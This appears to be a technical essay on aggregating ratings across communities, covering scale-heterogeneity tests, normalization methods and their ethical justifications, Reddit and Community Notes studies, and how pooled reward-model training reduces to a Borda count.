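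Forum 2's numbers are all half of forum 1's, so the two forums have the same preferences on different scales. In both, citing sources counts for twice as much as being funny. Forum 3 dislikes jokes, and no positive scale factor can turn 1.0 into −0.5.

Real estimates contain noise, so the numbers never match exactly. The test measures whether they are too far from proportional for chance to explain:

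1. Fit the model to each group separately, and add the two log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the log of the probability that the model gives to the choices people made.
2. Fit one set of weights to both groups together, but let their scales differ. As *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* explains, researchers usually set one group's scale to 1 and estimate the other's.
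3. Double the difference between the two results. If the groups share the same weights, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution.
4. If the groups pass, repeat the comparison with equal scales, to test whether the scales differ.

With K features, the separate models have 2K parameters in total and the joint model has K + 1, so the chi-squared distribution in the third step has K − 1 degrees of freedom. For three features, a statistic above 5.99 rejects equal preferences at the 5 percent level.

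Groups often fail this test. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found that preferences differed between South Africa and Zimbabwe (test statistic 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers couldn't test for a difference in scale and analysed the countries separately. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* likewise rejected pooling diagnosed people with undiagnosed people at high risk. If two forums failed this test, no choice of spread would make their preferences match.

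Researchers can still estimate relative scale when preferences differ, but they have to assume that the groups agree about something. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland and Sweden, assumes that people in both countries cared equally about the purpose of the research. That feature serves as the anchor item, but the researchers chose it because its estimated weights did not differ significantly in a model that ignored scale. If those weights, the products αβ, are about equal and the analyst assumes that the β's are equal, the α's will also come out about equal, so this way of choosing an anchor makes a difference in scale hard to find.

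Two small groups may pass the test because they provide too little data to detect a real difference. With millions of preference pairs, even trivial differences will lead to rejection, so an analyst should also look at how large the differences are. The best way is to compare ratios of weights within each group, such as how many jokes a citation is worth, because scale cancels out of a ratio. The weights themselves can mislead because their reported values change with arbitrary decisions about normalization, as Davis, Burton and Kragt showed with two experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*.

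### Weak preferences or erratic choices

Suppose forums 1 and 2 pass the test, with forum 2's scale at half of forum 1's. Forum 2's members may care half as much about every feature, or they may care just as much but choose twice as erratically. Both explanations predict the same choices. Stretching forum 2's scores would exaggerate its members' opinions if they care less, but would recover their real opinions if they only choose more erratically.

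Some researchers have tried to separate scale from taste for each individual. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both weights and scale vary randomly across people, partly in response to claims that many apparent differences in taste are differences in how randomly people choose. Hess and Rose argue that such attempts are misguided. Scale multiplies all of a person's weights, so differences in scale appear as correlations among the weights, which an ordinary model with correlated weights already allows for. In their view, adding a separate random scale can improve the fit only by allowing more flexible distributions, so a better fit is not evidence that the model has separated scale from taste.

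The objection doesn't apply to Swait and Louviere's test, where the scale belongs to a known group. But Hess and Rose warn that a group's scale can absorb differences in taste that the model leaves out. Suppose 60 percent of a forum's members always choose the funny answer and 40 percent never do. The forum chooses the funny answer 60 percent of the time, just as it would if every member had a mild taste for jokes. To tell these two cases apart, an analyst needs to know who made each choice. Hess and Rose also say that researchers should be able to separate random scale from taste when they have information about scale from a source other than the choices.

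### What 100 subreddits reward

Two studies of Reddit provide evidence that communities approve of different things. Both label each contribution by its rank within its own community, so differences in offset and spread can't affect the labels.

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) collected 11 million posts that appeared in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day. They compared posts only within subreddits because communities differ in size, norms and how generously they upvote. The analysis included about 813,000 posts and adjusted for the author's record and the time of posting.

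An increase of one standard deviation in readability raised the odds of a high score by 40 percent. The same increase in the share of sentences that were questions lowered the odds by 29 percent, and the same increase in toxicity lowered them by 5 percent. These effects are causal only if the researchers accounted for everything that influences both how people write and how readers vote. They are averages over all 100 communities, so they don't show how the communities differ.

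The researchers trained one classifier on posts from every subreddit and a separate one for each subreddit. The shared classifier ranked a random highly upvoted post above a random low-scoring one 65 percent of the time, and the separate ones averaged 73 percent. In the ten subreddits that gained most from their own classifier, this rate rose by 10 to 23 percentage points. They included nosleep, which publishes horror stories, and AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In the ten that lost most, the rate fell by 10 to 17 points. Many of these share memes or pictures, and the researchers suspect that the text of such posts contains too little information to train a classifier on one subreddit alone.

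In VASTU, the second study, separate training improved the best classifier by only one point. This may be because the classifier, a language model, can infer which subreddit a comment came from and apply that subreddit's norms even after training on all the subreddits together. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, gained four points, from 65 to 69 percent. Goyal and colleagues also think that more capable models can partly make up for the lack of community-specific training. A pooled model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that communities share the same norms.

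VASTU also contains estimates of what each kind of community rewards. The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Positive numbers mean that a feature pushed predictions toward approval on average:

| Feature of the comment | Advice subreddits | Science subreddits |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, agreeable or supportive language | +0.121 | −0.048 |
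| "I" and similar words | +0.098 | −0.070 |
| Questions | −0.067 | +0.036 |

The signs fit the communities' purposes, since personal experience is more useful in advice than in science. But an average contribution can also depend on how often a community uses such language, so the table is weaker evidence of opposite norms than it looks. There were only three subreddits of each kind, although feature importance rankings were fairly similar among the three (average correlation of 0.71).

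Reading a forum's rules is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. *The Language of Approval* examined the rules of five subreddits and found mostly restrictions, demands for civility and formatting instructions. The rules rarely explained what kind of writing members reward.

### A forum with stricter standards of evidence

Suppose a casual forum and a strict one rate the same three answers:

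| Answer | Casual forum | Strict forum | Casual, z-score | Strict, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sourced | 4.5 | 4.5 | +1.22 | +1.28 |
| Partly sourced | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Unsourced | 3.5 | 1.0 | −1.22 | −1.16 |

The casual forum finds the unsourced answer slightly worse than the others, and the strict forum finds it unacceptable. Z-scores preserve the order but make the forums look almost identical. That does little harm if a developer only wants to pick the best of the three answers, but it matters a lot if the only answer available is unsourced and the developer has to decide whether to show it. Mean-centering preserves the rating gaps, 3.5 stars in the strict forum and 1 star in the casual one, but removes the strict forum's lower overall opinion of the answers.

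These ratings alone can't prove that the strict forum has a different norm, because an offset and a wider spread would explain them almost as well. The analyst could check by having both forums rate things that don't need sources, such as photographs. If the strict forum's gaps are wider for those too, it probably has a habit of using more of the scale. If they are wider only when sources are involved, the forum has a stricter standard of evidence.

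A general-purpose AI judge may not recover what normalization removed. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 mistakes GPT-4o made on VASTU and found that the model often applied the wrong standard of evidence, especially in science and question-and-answer communities. In forums such as AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked nuance.

### A group whose language the models handle badly

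Suppose English speakers score three replies 60, 70 and 80, and speakers of another language score three replies in their own language 20, 30 and 40. All the local normalizations make the two sets identical. They preserve each group's ranking, which is all that preference pairs would have recorded, but they erase a 40-point gap that may be the most important result in the data. A reward model trained on the normalized scores would learn that the best of three bad replies is as good as the best of three good ones, and a report of average satisfaction by language would show no problem.

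A developer could test whether the second group is merely harsh by asking its members to rate replies written by fluent speakers. If they give those replies 80, they aren't harsh, and the models are giving them poor replies. The developer can't use PRISM for this test because all its participants wrote in English.

PRISM does show that the subjects people raise can have a similar effect. Replies containing a refusal scored about 9 points lower than others of similar length and format. Someone who mostly raises subjects that trigger refusals will therefore have a low average without being a harsh rater, and subtracting that average would hide the effect of the refusals.

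### An indifferent group

As the earlier example of random voting showed, z-scores and ranks magnify an indifferent group's noise. Preference pairs do the same, because a gap of one point then counts as much as a gap of 90. Kirk and colleagues counted ratings within 5 points of each other as ties, and found that 20 percent of comparisons in the PRISM dataset were ties. Dropping those comparisons, or labelling them as ties, keeps them from entering training as firm preferences.

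Normalization also erases indifference, which can be useful to know about. If one group strongly prefers one answer and the other would accept any answer, a developer can satisfy the first group with almost no loss to the second. After z-scoring, both groups appear to care equally, so the developer sees a conflict that doesn't exist.

### A forum that rewards abuse

Suppose 12 percent of a forum's 10,000 readers upvote an insulting reply and 10 percent upvote a polite one. In a second forum of the same size, 5 percent upvote the insulting reply and 30 percent upvote the polite one. Adding the rates gives the polite reply 40 and the insulting one 17. If the rates are converted to z-scores within each forum, each reply gets +1 in one forum and −1 in the other, so they tie. The first forum's mild preference for the insult cancels the second's much stronger preference for politeness. Checking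 for noise wouldn't catch this, because the two-point gap in the first forum is 200 votes, far more than chance would explain.

Mean-centering preserves the sizes of the gaps, so the polite reply still wins. But no normalization changes the first forum's order, and none should, because its members really prefer the insult. Whether a developer should act on that preference is an ethical question that can't be answered by better measurement.

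The evidence on how often communities reward hostility is mixed. In *The Language of Approval*, toxicity slightly lowered a post's odds of a high score. In VASTU, however, when a comment the community liked was compared with one it didn't, the liked comment was less toxic only 45 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The first result is for posts and adjusts for other features of the writing, while the second is for comments and makes no adjustments.

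Some comments that software marks as toxic may be harmless. GPT-4o often rejected comments in VASTU for swearing, even when they attacked nobody and the community considered swearing normal. A developer who removes every comment with a high toxicity score could therefore erase an ordinary difference in manners along with the abuse. To separate the two, the developer would need labels from people who know the community.

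## Deciding how much each community counts

Putting communities' scores on a common scale doesn't settle how much each community should count. To pool the scores for item i, an analyst calculates:

pooled score of item i = Σ w_c × (community c's score for item i)

The weight w_c is a separate choice. In the two-forum example, the plain answer won under z-scores because both forums had a weight of 1. The funny answer wins if the large forum's weight is more than 1.19 times the small forum's, and the sourced answer wins if it is less than 0.79 times. Precision weights, which favour groups with more ratings, make an average more accurate, but they aren't a basis for deciding who deserves a say.

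### Votes, people or communities

| Equal weight for each | Favours | Winner in the example | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Large communities and people who vote often | Funny | Vote more, or recruit voters |
| Person | Large communities | Funny | Recruit people, or open extra accounts |
| Community | Members of small communities | Sourced with approval rates, plain with z-scores | Split a community, or flood a small one |

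Counting votes gives a different result from counting people when some people rate far more than others. The PRISM participants in Raj's tests gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, so if every rating counts equally, the most active person counts 24 times as much as the least active. Ratings are also unevenly distributed among raters on Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) measured a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for this, on a scale from 0, if everyone rates equally often, to nearly 1, if one person does all the rating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's algorithm with different sets of raters and found that a small group of very active ones had a disproportionate influence on which notes appeared.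 Dividing each person's votes by the number they cast would give everyone the same total weight, but someone who carefully rated many items would then have little influence on any of them.

If each community has equal weight, one reader in the small forum counts as much as 50 in the large one. This stops the large forum from winning every disagreement, but it makes the result depend on how readers are divided into communities. If the large forum split into two forums with the same approval rates, the funny answer would win with a summed z-score of +1.15, compared with +0.16 for the plain answer and −1.31 for the sourced one, even though no reader had changed their mind.

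Small communities are also easy to flood. If the analyst adds approval rates, 36 newcomers could make the funny answer beat the sourced one by joining the small forum and upvoting only the funny answer. If the analyst compares raw totals instead, the sourced answer would need 551 more upvotes to win.

Weighting each forum by the square root of its readership is a compromise. It gives the large forum about seven times the small one's weight, so the funny answer still wins. It also means that if a forum splits into two equal halves, their combined weight is 41 percent higher than the original forum's.

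### Spread as a hidden weight

Doubling all of a community's scores has the same effect on the pooled ranking as doubling its weight. A community's influence on the ranking therefore depends on its weight times the standard deviation of its scores, w_c × s_c. When the analyst added approval rates, both forums had a weight of 1, but the small forum had about four times as much influence because its standard deviation was 10.3 points and the other's was 2.4.

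Communities whose scores remain more spread out after normalization still have more influence on the combined result. Mean-centering leaves the spread unchanged, z-scores equalize the standard deviations, and min-max scaling equalizes only the distance between the highest and lowest scores. Choosing a method therefore partly determines how much each community counts, and economists and philosophers have debated this choice as an ethical question.

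### Range normalization

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended a version of min-max scaling in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Their rule scales each person's utilities (numbers for how much the person values each outcome) so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds the results across people. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Dhillon and Mertens proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies weakened versions of those conditions.

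The main objection to range normalization is that it ignores how scores are distributed between the extremes. Suppose one forum gives 50 items a 0 and 50 items a 1, while another gives one item a 0, one a 1, and the other 98 about 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but the first forum's standard deviation is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.07, so the first has about seven times as much influence.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give a more dramatic example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, though they intend the method for combining people's preferences too. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalization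 makes a lie as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. Under this method, Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the first theory falls to 0.000001 percent.

### The equal-say argument for variance normalization

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively recommend equalizing the variance instead, which amounts to using z-scores. Applied to communities, their first argument has four premises:

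1. A community that gives every item the same score has no say, because adding its scores can't change the order.
2. A community's say is the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores.
3. The right measure is ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each item and all items counting equally.
4. Communities should have an equal say.

The set of equal scores nearest to a community's actual scores gives every item the community's mean. The distance to it is √Σ(score − mean)², which equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of items. Communities that have scored the same number of items therefore have an equal say only if their standard deviations are equal. In the running example, this distance is 17.8 points for the small forum's approval rates and 4.2 points for the large forum's.

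The first premise is hard to dispute. The second measures how hard a community pushes, not how often it gets its way, so a community that disagrees with all the others can have an equal say and still lose every time. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which uses straight-line distance. Adding up the absolute differences instead would support equalizing the average distance from the median, and counting only the largest difference would support range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede it isn't obviously correct. The fourth premise needs a separate defence for communities, since people may deserve an equal say even if the groups they belong to do not.

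In the second argument, a community's say is the effect of giving it slightly more weight. If that effect is measured by the chance of changing the decision, the analyst gives communities an equal say by equalizing the average absolute difference between their scores for pairs of items. If it also includes how much the change improves the decision by the community's own scores, the analyst should equalize the variance instead. The variance result assumes that the analyst uses the same normalized scores to make the decision and to measure the improvement.

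Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that such normalization rules are arbitrary. Sepielli asked why anyone should equalize the gap between the highest and lowest values rather than, for example, the gap between the highest value and the mean. The reply is that some rules treat mirror-image opinions differently. Suppose one forum gives nine items 4 stars and one item 1 star, while another gives nine items 2 stars and one item 5 stars. The gap between the highest score and the mean is 0.3 in the first forum and 2.7 in the second, so equalizing it would stretch the first forum's scores nine times as much as the second's. Range and variance normalization both treat the two forums alike.

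The choice of items also affects how much each community counts. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to cloned options as one test of a normalization. Range normalization passes because posting the same answer twice changes neither the best score nor the worst, but variance normalization fails because the duplicate changes the standard deviation.

Normalizing separately for each decision can also produce contradictory choices. With only two options, every community that has a preference gives one a score of +1 and the other −1, however strongly it feels, so the result is a majority vote among communities. If three forums rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the options are compared two at a time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalize across all the decisions someone might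 face. For a forum, the nearest equivalent is to normalize by the standard deviation of all its past ratings.

### Communities with little at stake

Variance normalization amplifies the scores of communities that hardly care, which is how z-scores let the indifferent forum's accidental votes cancel another forum's strong preference. The proposal leaves a community's scores alone if they are all exactly equal, but it stretches even a tiny preference to the same spread as a strong one.

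One reply is that normalizing across all decisions still lets stakes vary between questions. If a forum cares about medicine but not grammar, its normalized ratings will differ a lot between medical answers and only a little between grammar answers. The objection still holds for a community that cares little about anything.

Defenders of equal variance can also argue that a forum's narrow scores don't prove that it cares less. If nobody can compare how strongly different forums feel, the analyst still needs some rule, and equal variance is a principled one. But this argument is no longer convincing when anchor items show that the forum uses the whole scale for other things.

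A third reply appeals to fairness. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for someone whose preferences are so strong that they would decide every collective choice. A society might limit that person's influence even if the preferences are real. Critics of giving moral theories an equal say answer that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Communities consist of people, so the appeal to fairness is stronger for them. But fairness could just as well justify giving each person an equal say, which would give the large forum 50 times the small one's weight.

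### Multiplying approval across groups

Some rules avoid weighing one group's gain against another's loss by looking for items that several groups approve of. Polis, an online platform for public consultations, asks people to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and sorts them into opinion groups by how they vote. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' smoothed approval shares:

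group-informed consensus = product over groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

If every reader in the running example counts as a vote, with no upvote meaning disagreement, the scores are:

| Answer | Large forum | Small forum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 0.030 | 0.302 | 0.0091 |
| Funny, unsourced | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.0049 |
| Plain | 0.060 | 0.203 | 0.0122 |

The plain answer wins, as it did under the sum of logs, which also amounts to multiplying. Apart from the effect of smoothing, a forum therefore gains no influence by upvoting everything more freely, but it can still gain influence by splitting. If the large forum became four forums with the same approval rates, the funny answer would win. Polis is less vulnerable to splitting because it groups people by their votes, regardless of which communities they say they belong to.

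The smoothing works better for Polis than for upvotes. A group that hasn't voted on a statement contributes (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which is a neutral starting point when people can disagree explicitly. In the example, though, no answer comes near 50 percent approval. If only the large forum had seen a joke, and 9 percent of its readers upvoted it, the joke would score 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 and beat all three answers. For upvotes, the default should be close to a forum's usual approval rate.

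### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, but it places them along a line instead of sorting them into groups. Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits this model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall level of ratings, i_u is the rater's offset, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The model estimates the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes from the rater's own side. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for publishing a note as i_n of at least 0.40 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

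Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.4 for all of them. The 900 all rate a note 1 and the 100 all rate it 0. The note's average rating is 0.9, but to fit both groups the model needs i_n + f_n = 0.6 and i_n − f_n = −0.4. This gives i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, so the note fails. If both sides had given it an average of 0.9, i_n would have been 0.5 and f_n zero, and it would have passed. Without the penalties described next, two sides of equal size would produce the same result, so the rule gives weight to each side rather than each person.

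The software also penalizes large values of i_n, which has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76 to reach the threshold after the effects of each rater's offset and viewpoint are subtracted, while one with 100 needs 0.44. As Laprevotte points out, a mildly favourable rating can therefore count against a note if its adjusted value is below 0.40.

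X fits separate versions of the model to different sets of ratings. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the system's documentation, describes a Core model for places where the program is well established, such as the United States, an Expansion model for places where it is newer, and further models for particular topics. None of these models is defined by language. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in the smallest language communities appear less often mainly because they get fewer ratings. When the number of ratings per note is held constant, the share of Greek notes published rises from 7.76 to 11.68 percent, above the global rate of 10.85 percent, and only Hindi remains below the global rate.

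The agreement rule seems to work in other countries, but it publishes few notes on the most divisive subjects. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the inferred viewpoints with political positions in 13 countries and found that they captured each country's main political divide. In the United States, 39 percent of notes about scams and impersonation became public, compared with 6 percent of notes about presidential candidates and parties. A developer who collected feedback this way would get the least guidance on the most divisive questions.

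A model that places people on a single line can also miss disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two dimensions and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their i_n was low in both versions of the model.

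### From the average to the worst-off group

Another approach is to give more weight to whichever group likes an answer least. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, first estimate a reward, r_c, for each person or group, and then combine the rewards with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

pooled reward = (1/α) × log(average of e^(α × r_c))

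At α = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, low rewards count for more, until only the lowest matters. Positive values favour the most satisfied group. Park and colleagues justify this family of formulas with six axioms. For example, symmetry requires that who holds which opinion not matter, and translation independence requires that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards leave the choice unchanged. Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never make the result worse, which rules out positive values of α.

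When the rewards are approval rates in percentage points, the sourced answer has the highest average. The plain answer moves into first place at an α of about −0.06. It also ranks first if only the lowest rate counts, because its lowest rate is 6 percent, compared with 5 percent for the funny answer and 3 percent for the sourced one.

A worst-off rule is very sensitive to rating habits. If the large forum's members upvoted a third as often, its rates would be 1, 3 and 2 percent, the lowest of any community for every answer. The large forum would then decide the result alone, and the funny answer would win.

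Sen's distinction between comparable units and comparable levels explains this sensitivity. Ranking answers by their total scores requires only comparable units, meaning that a one-point gain means the same in every community. Levels don't matter for this ranking because adding a constant to one community's scores raises every answer's total equally. Identifying the worst-off group also requires comparable levels, but z-scores erase the differences in level between communities.

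Park and colleagues compare their work with two other papers from about the same time. Chakraborty and colleagues focused on the worst-off principle, while Zhong and colleagues studied rules whose choices don't depend on the scale of the rewards. One such rule, Nash bargaining, scores each answer by multiplying the groups' gains over their worst options. In the running example, the sourced and funny answers score 0 and the plain one scores 3 × 15 = 45. This rule doesn't require comparable levels or units, but it gives a zero to any answer that some group ranks last.

 

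*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) reports that pooling lets majority preferences dominate, and that training separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent. But the 60 raters were simulated and split evenly into three groups, so no group was a majority. The pooled model also did worse than guessing, which suggests that it had problems besides how it weighted groups.

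### Exaggerating to get more influence

Raters who know how an analyst will combine their scores may exaggerate. With raw or mean-centered scores, someone whose honest ratings of two answers are 4 and 3 can quadruple the gap by giving them 5 and 1. Z-scores, min-max scaling and ranks prevent people from gaining influence by stretching all their scores, but people can still exaggerate only some of them.

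Suppose someone's honest ratings of ten answers are evenly spaced, but they want to help their favourite beat the runner-up. After min-max scaling, the honest gap between those two is 0.11. Moving the runner-up to the bottom raises it to 1, the most this method allows, and the same tactic works with ranks. With z-scores, the honest gap is 0.35, but the rater can raise it to 4.47 by putting the favourite at the top, the runner-up at the bottom and the other eight answers in the middle. This maximum grows with the number of answers, reaching about 14 for 100 answers, so an analyst who uses z-scores should cap them.

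With preference pairs, a rater can lie about which option they prefer but can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Medians also help, because raising a score that is already above the median has no effect, and Mehestan limits how far any one voter can move a result. No method completely removes the incentive to lie. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization is open to lying unless it lets one party dictate the outcome or sometimes picks an option when another would be better for everyone. Park and colleagues propose charging raters based on their reports, in a way designed to make honesty each rater's best strategy. This might work with paid annotators, but a forum can't easily charge people for voting.

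Rules based on agreement between communities give raters a different incentive, to appear neutral or to pass as members of the other side. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the Community Notes model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint, and that neutral raters' judgments affect a note's helpfulness score most. They propose giving more influence to raters whose judgments, after adjusting for viewpoint, match the notes' estimated quality. On widely rated notes, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy, and simulated coordinated attacks changed its scores much less than the original's. However, a community with an unusual but sincere idea of helpfulness could lose influence along with the manipulators.

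Organized groups can also target particular items. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes Telegram users who tried to push published notes out of view. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress targeted helpful notes. Rescaling doesn't stop this, because each recruit can use the scale normally.

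## Training reward models on many communities

Developers who train a reward model on preference pairs from many communities usually put all the pairs into one dataset and minimize the average loss, without rescaling scores or choosing weights for the communities. The Bradley–Terry formula then determines which rating habits cancel out, and each community's influence depends on how many pairs it contributes.

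### What a preference pair cancels

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If a community has an offset of a and a spread of b, that difference is:

(a + b·v_A) − (a + b·v_B) = b·(v_A − v_B)

Anything that adds the same amount to the scores of both responses in a pair, such as a rater's offset, cancels when the two scores are compared. This is why correcting raters' offsets in PEBS could not change the order within a pair.

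Differences in spread between communities partly carry over into the labels. Widening the gaps between a community's scores doesn't by itself change its labels, because a label records only which response won. Spread does matter when some of the noise doesn't stretch with it, such as luck in which readers turn up. A narrow spread then makes the labels more random, and the reward model learns smaller differences from them. As in the Swait–Louviere test, researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether members care less or choose more erratically.

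Filtering the pairs can make the spread of a community's ratings affect the reward model again. In the running example, the two forums each supply three pairs and disagree about all three, so a reward model trained on all six would score the three answers equally. Suppose the developer keeps only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's votes. The large forum still ranks funny and plain above sourced, and the small forum still ranks sourced and plain above funny. But the filter removes both pairs that plain lost, because the winner had only 1.5 times as many votes, so plain now comes first. A minimum gap in stars would have a similar effect, since it would remove more pairs from communities with a narrow spread.

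### Busy threads and busy communities

A thread with n comments yields up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten comments give up to 45 pairs and 50 comments give up to 1,225, so a thread with five times as many comments can have about 27 times as much weight in training. Audience size affects this indirectly, because larger audiences usually write more comments. Three comments give at most three pairs whether 200 people or 10,000 saw them.

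The extra pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. All 1,225 labels come from the scores of 50 comments, and a comment that got a lucky early vote appears in 49 of the pairs.

One remedy is to limit how many pairs each thread can supply. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) kept at most five pairs per thread in a dataset drawn from 187 subreddits. Wang and colleagues sampled two responses from each post for WorldPM. These limits stop a few very large threads from dominating, but communities with more threads still supply more pairs. Kumar and colleagues ended up with 706,981 training pairs from subreddits about gender and sexuality and 28,645 from subreddits about history. Because they trained separate models on these subjects, the first group couldn't outweigh the second, as it would have by about 25 to 1 in a pooled dataset.

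A developer can choose the weights directly by averaging the loss within each community first:

total loss = Σ w_c × (average of −log P over community c's pairs)

Ordinary training is the case where w_c is proportional to the number of pairs from community c. Equal weights give a forum with 100 pairs as much influence as one with 100,000, but they also magnify the small forum's noise, and the model may memorize that forum's pairs instead of learning its norms.

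### Pooled training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when people who disagree have labelled its pairs. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the model can't see, such as which community was judging. They proved that the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman:

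Borda count of A = A's share of wins against each other response, averaged over those responses

The proof compares A's predicted and actual win rates at the end of training. If A wins more often than the model predicts, raising A's score reduces the loss, and if A wins less often, lowering the score does. At the optimum, A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, apart from a small adjustment that keeps scores from growing without limit. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the equality of predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but notes that early versions assumed all the preferences came from a single Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues dropped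 that assumption.

Their theorem still requires unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Developers break the second condition when they filter pairs of forum responses by vote ratio or posting time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles within each group. Pooling preference pairs therefore has the same effect as converting each community's scores to ranks and averaging them, weighted by number of judgments. This explains why the six pairs in the running example produced a three-way tie, as ranks did. If the large forum supplied even slightly more pairs than the small one, the funny answer would win.

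Like ranks, a Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent are high-income, other content is worth 1 to everyone, and information about the grants is worth 10 to low-income students and nothing to the rest. The grant information is worth more on average, 2 compared with 1. But it loses 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower.

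A Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A-B-C and 40 percent rank them B-C-A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so it averages 70 percent and gets the highest reward. Without C in the dataset, A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such violations of majority rule among the failures that reward models inherit from Borda. Raters can also vote tactically under Borda, as they can with ranks.

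The result is harmless if disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, because the reward model then ranks responses by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. To learn how strongly communities feel, a developer has to collect data other than comparisons.

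Later researchers have sought alternatives to the Borda rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result match pairwise majorities when these majorities are consistent with one another. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a language model trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model would always give the response with the highest Borda count. It proposes making the model's behaviour reflect each group's share of the population instead.

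Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, with nothing in the data to mark which labels were which. One version explained 89 percent of the variation in value when trained on the helpfulness labels and 77 percent when trained on the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent when trained on both. A developer could treat a drop like this as a sign that a dataset combines groups with different standards.

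The predicted range also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of these prompts. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the best version preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 percent, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Using a low score penalizes answers that do very badly under one set of labels, much like the worst-off rules for combining groups.

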